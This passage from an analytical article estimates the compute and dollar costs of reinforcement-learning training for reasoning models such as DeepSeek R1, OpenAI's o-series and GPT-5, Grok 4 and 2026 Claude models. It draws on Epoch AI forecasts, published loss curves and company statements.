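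At R1's launch price of $2.20 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs about a tenth of a cent, and one 30 times as long costs 3.3 cents. After about 9 million answers, the difference exceeds the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1's reasoning stage. DeepSeek's own costs may have been lower than its price, but a popular model would still reach that point soon after release. Long answers can also cost more per token, because the attention computation for each token grows with the length of the text.

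More RL can also lower the cost of using a model. In Ord's comparison, o3 had ten times as much RL as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. If the same held for R1-Zero, whose RL cost $202,000, a tenfold increase would cost another $1.8 million. It would save money overall if the company would otherwise spend more than about $2.7 million on answering users. If the original RL had cost as much as V3's pretraining, that threshold would be about $72 million.

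The saving disappears if users ask the better model harder questions and let it reason for just as long. They then get better answers for the same price, and the developer spends as much as before to serve them.

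## How large the reasoning stage has become at frontier companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't publish what each stage of training costs. The public evidence of their spending on RL consists of one executive's rough dollar figures, charts without absolute amounts, outside estimates of total compute, and test scores. The dollar figures are the most direct evidence of cost, and the test scores are the weakest because they measure the results of training rather than the resources it used.

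### Amodei's figures from January 2025

Epoch AI quotes a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek in which Dario Amodei wrote that RL spending was still "small for all players" and that increasing it from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

Epoch AI thought the two smaller amounts might be hypothetical rather than the costs of real models, and pointed out that Amodei could only guess at other companies' costs from Anthropic's own experience. He was also arguing that DeepSeek's success did not weaken the case for restricting chip exports, and he attributed that success partly to a new method that was still cheap for everyone. Even so, the $294,000 that DeepSeek disclosed eight months later falls within his range.

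In the same essay, Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, a $1 million RL stage would have added 2% to 5%, similar to the 5% for R1. The comparison only illustrates scale, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model.

### From o1 to o3

OpenAI released o3 about four months after o1. In the livestream announcing it, the company showed a chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute. The chart placed o3 at ten times the compute of o1, but the presenters didn't explain what the horizontal axis measured.

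Epoch AI argues that the chart's compute axis almost certainly shows only reasoning training. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used one ten-thousandth as much compute as o3, yet it scored about 25% on AIME. If the axis showed total training compute, a model with so little training would probably have failed at AIME altogether. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 on barely pretrained base models, which would make little sense.

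The chart therefore gives a fairly reliable ratio between o3's reasoning training and o1's, but not the amount for o1. If o1's reasoning training had cost as much as R1's, o3's would have cost about $3 million. If o1's had cost $1 million, Amodei's figure, o3's would have cost $10 million. Both estimates for o3 may be too low, because o1 was much more expensive to run than R1 and was probably a larger model.

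Similar scores are a risky basis for using R1 as a stand-in for o1. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning also did well on reasoning tests, but Epoch AI estimates that its RL took 90 steps and about 460 million tokens, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute. Even at the low utilisation estimated earlier for R1-Zero, this RL would have cost less than $600. Phi-4-reasoning needed so little RL because Microsoft had first fine-tuned it on answers from OpenAI's o3-mini.

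### A forecast that RL would soon hit a limit

In May 2025, Epoch AI expected that if RL training compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had from o1 to o3, it would match the largest training runs in existence within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year. Epoch AI thought that progress in reasoning models might then slow.

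How soon RL catches up depends on how far behind it started. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, a summary of the analysis, put typical reasoning stages at 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with more than 10²⁶ for the entire training of xAI's Grok 3. The upper end of that range came mostly from Epoch AI's early estimate for R1, which was about 45 times too high, judging by the settings DeepSeek later published.

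The table shows how many months after January 2025 RL would match the largest runs, assuming those runs began at 10²⁶ FLOP and grew fourfold a year. The last row compares GPU-hours instead of FLOP, because RL uses more chip time per operation than pretraining.

| Starting point for RL | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for R1, in FLOP | 8 months | 11 months | 15 months |
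| R1-Zero's published settings, in FLOP | 14 months | 19 months | 26 months |
| R1-Zero's reported GPU-hours | 10 months | 15 months | 19 months |

With the corrected figure and the middle growth rate, RL would have caught up with pretraining in FLOP around August 2026 instead of the end of 2025. It would have caught up in cost a few months earlier. The error delays the forecast by only months because RL compute that grows tenfold every four months makes up a factor of 45 in about seven months.

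The growth rate is the weaker assumption because it rests on a single jump between two successive models at one company, when the amounts involved were small. Epoch AI also listed reasons growth might stop sooner, including a shortage of suitable training problems and the cost of experiments to find which problems and scoring methods work. If OpenAI needed several trial runs for each successful one, the trials would have taken up the available chips long before the final run got that large.

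### Grok 4 and the units of a chart

In July 2025, two months after the forecast, xAI presented a chart for Grok 4 in which RL was about as large as pretraining. If the chart was accurate, xAI had already reached the limit. But xAI didn't express the comparison in FLOP or GPU-hours, and the two would imply very different costs.

An operation in RL costs about 2.3 times as much as one in pretraining under the utilisation ranges in the main text of Denain and Wu's study, and about nine times as much at R1-Zero's speed. The table applies these two multiples to equal-sized bars.

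| What the equal bars measured | RL's share of FLOP | RL's share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 50% | 70–90% |
| Chip time | 10–30% | 50% |

Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's amortised cost at $500 million. RL would account for $250 million of that if the bars measured chip time, and $350 million to $450 million if they measured FLOP. Either way, it would be the first known reasoning stage to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, as Amodei had predicted, and would have cost about a thousand times as much as R1's.

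These amounts depend on the accuracy of the chart and the estimate. Launch presentations are meant to impress, and xAI had a reason to make the RL bar look large because it was promoting a reasoning model. The chart is good evidence that xAI spent far more on RL than DeepSeek had, but weak evidence that RL cost exactly as much as pretraining.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI increased reasoning's share of training in a different way. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier GPT release was roughly a hundred times larger than the last. On that trend, pretraining GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. But according to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training.

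GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, was a disappointment. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Such a result gives a company good reason to run RL on a smaller base model, which also makes each rollout cheaper to generate.

The lower total is weak evidence of how much OpenAI spent on RL. As an invented example, suppose GPT-4.5 took 100 units of compute, nearly all of it pretraining, and GPT-5 took 20 units of pretraining and 20 of RL. RL would then be as large as pretraining, although the total had fallen by 60%. If a unit of RL cost 2.3 times as much as a unit of pretraining, GPT-5 would cost as much as 66 units of pretraining, still less than GPT-4.5. If it cost nine times as much, GPT-5 would cost as much as 200 units, or twice as much as GPT-4.5. A model can therefore use less compute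 than its predecessor and still cost more to train.

Epoch AI limited its claim to the final training run. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also thought that OpenAI would probably return to larger runs once it had learned to make good use of more post-training, and that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

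In its convergence forecast, Epoch AI imagined RL growing until it met a rising limit set by the largest training runs. With GPT-5, OpenAI may instead have brought RL and pretraining closer by shrinking pretraining, which would make RL a large share of training without making it especially expensive.

### What the loss curves show

Two disclosures in late 2026 gave outsiders a better view of pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the same kind of data for his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

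Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI's figure of 0.904 for GPT-4o corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to about 47%.

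Loss is measured on the base model, so RL cannot affect it. Comparing loss with the finished model's test scores therefore helps separate the effects of pretraining from those of RL. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes its loss curves in a rare disclosure and reveals three powerful internal models") lists both. The scores are from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one scale.

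| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses can't be compared because each company used its own test text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the AECI scores also come from different test settings. Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Comparisons between models from the same company are safer.

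GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower, which fits Epoch AI's account of why OpenAI turned to post-training. Claude Sonnet gained 10.5 points over three versions with no visible improvement in loss.

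None of this shows what the training cost in dollars. The score rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, and by another 6.5 from o1 to o3, which used ten times as much reasoning compute. If o1's reasoning training cost $1 million, the first 15.5 points cost $1 million and the next 6.5 cost another $9 million. Whatever o1's actual cost was, each point cost over 20 times as much in the second step as in the first. An analyst can't tell from the scores alone how much a gain cost.

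Some of the gains came from sources other than RL. Post-training also includes fine-tuning, which can improve with better examples, and reasoning models write longer answers on the tests. Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the benefit of reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to longer thinking.

### Did pretraining stand still?

The loss curves also suggest that RL's share of training may not have risen steadily. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

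In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The lines show pretraining loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Radar Digital reports that METR's range for the speedup is four to ten times, and that capability scores did not accelerate to the same degree.

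One plausible explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, followed by several larger runs (gw, 2026, in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong). If that is right, RL's share of compute grew in 2024 and 2025 partly because pretraining didn't, and that share may have shrunk again in 2026. A reasoning share measured for a 2025 model would then be a poor guide to GPT-6.

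The evidence for a long standstill has some weaknesses. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The test also used only a small amount of text, which came from OpenAI's own code. More importantly for cost, OpenAI could have made the base model much cheaper while keeping the same loss. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would settle the question.

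In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reasoning RL arrived late at Anthropic. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast around mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The pattern is suggestive, but it is very indirect evidence about spending. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI coding agents that help with its research, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained 7.6 points at the same loss in February 2025.

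Companies may also find it harder to say where pretraining ends. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that a shared limit on pretraining loss would push developers towards heavy RL on smaller, cheaper base models. They might even move some next-token training into the RL stage to stay under the limit. A reported RL cost would then include work that other developers count as pretraining.

### Most Claude models of 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP

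On the day of Kaplan's post, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread.

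This is the most useful disclosure so far about the size of the whole final run at a leading company. The total is also an upper limit on RL. The disclosure doesn't show how the total divides between stages, so RL could be 5% of it or 60%.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, which may be the most capable models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that the Mythos and Fable models probably exceeded the threshold, and perhaps Opus 5.5 did too. He guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5, were below it. Anthropic hasn't confirmed any of this. Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and he halved his estimate of the chips used for them after McCandlish's statement. Even outsiders who follow Anthropic's training compute closely were evidently estimating it poorly.

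It is also slightly unclear what the total counts. It may leave out the computing for generating rollouts, which is at least a quarter of the operations in RL. It may mix 8-bit and 16-bit operations, which take different amounts of chip time. If Anthropic distilled a model from a larger one, the smaller model's total presumably excludes the larger model's training.

Kaplan attributes the low totals to better methods. According to 机器之心, he wrote that algorithmic progress now drives most of the growth in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it. Anthropic's total compute bill can therefore be enormous even if its final runs are small. Small final runs also make laws that apply only above 10²⁶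 FLOP less effective.

The disclosure allows a better check of Epoch AI's forecast that RL growth would have to slow. From o3's release in April 2025 to November 2026, tenfold growth every four months would have multiplied RL compute by about 56,000. Even if o3 had used only ten times as much RL compute as R1-Zero, a model growing at that rate would now need about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP for RL, or 70 times McCandlish's limit for all of training. RL growth has therefore clearly slowed for most Claude models.

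Two other parts of the forecast were less accurate. It predicted that total compute would keep rising fourfold a year, but many leading models in 2026 used less than Grok 3 had in early 2025. The predicted slowdown in progress hasn't obviously happened either. Within 2026, the AECI score of Anthropic's Fable models rose from 169.9 for Fable 5 to 179.4 for Fable 5.2, almost as much as the Sonnet models had gained in the eight months from version 3.5 to 3.7. An unreleased Anthropic model from November scored 186.3. Epoch AI had noted that better data and algorithms might keep reasoning models improving after growth in their compute slowed.

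### What 10²⁶ FLOP costs

The cost formula from the start converts McCandlish's limit into dollars. Epoch AI uses a peak of about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second for an H100, notes that large training runs usually reach 30–40% of it, and takes $2 as a typical cloud price per GPU-hour. At 35% utilisation:

- One GPU gets through 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 3,600, or 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, per hour.
- 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 79 million GPU-hours.
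- At $2 each, the cost is about $160 million.

Anthropic also trains on chips from Google and Amazon, so the H100 is only a stand-in. If all the arithmetic were 8-bit, the H100's peak speed would double and the cost would fall to about $80 million. With Denain and Wu's middle values, which are lower for utilisation and slightly higher for price, the cost is $260 million.

All these figures treat the whole run as pretraining. RL keeps chips less busy than pretraining does, so the same number of operations takes more GPU-hours. The table keeps the total at 10²⁶ FLOP and pretraining at 35% utilisation, and changes only the RL. The 10% figure is the middle of the range in the main text of Denain and Wu's study, and the 4% figure is the estimate for R1-Zero.

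| RL's share of FLOP | Total cost with RL at 10% | RL's share of that cost | Total cost with RL at 4% | RL's share of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $159 million | 0% | $159 million | 0% |
| 10% | $198 million | 28% | $282 million | 49% |
| 30% | $278 million | 60% | $528 million | 79% |
| 50% | $357 million | 78% | $774 million | 90% |

The 4% columns are probably too pessimistic for a large company in 2026. R1-Zero was an early run, and newer systems that generate and train at the same time waste much less chip time. But even at 10%, a model with equal FLOP in both stages would cost more than twice what the simple conversion gives, and RL would account for over three-quarters of the cost.

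The same arithmetic puts an upper limit on the cost of reasoning training. If all the compute for a model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP went to RL, it would cost $556 million at 10% utilisation and $1.4 billion at 4%, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Real models also use compute for pretraining, so the final RL run for most Claude models of 2026 almost certainly cost less than the "billions" in Amodei's essay, unless Anthropic pays far more per GPU-hour.

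It could have cost much less than that limit. If a model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a tenth of that was RL at 10% utilisation, the RL would cost about $28 million, which is still nearly a hundred times what DeepSeek reported for R1's entire reasoning stage.

The possible exceptions are the most likely to involve larger sums. Nesov, a commenter, guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a pretraining run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. At the pretraining rate, these would cost about $480 million and $2.4 billion. The second figure excludes RL.
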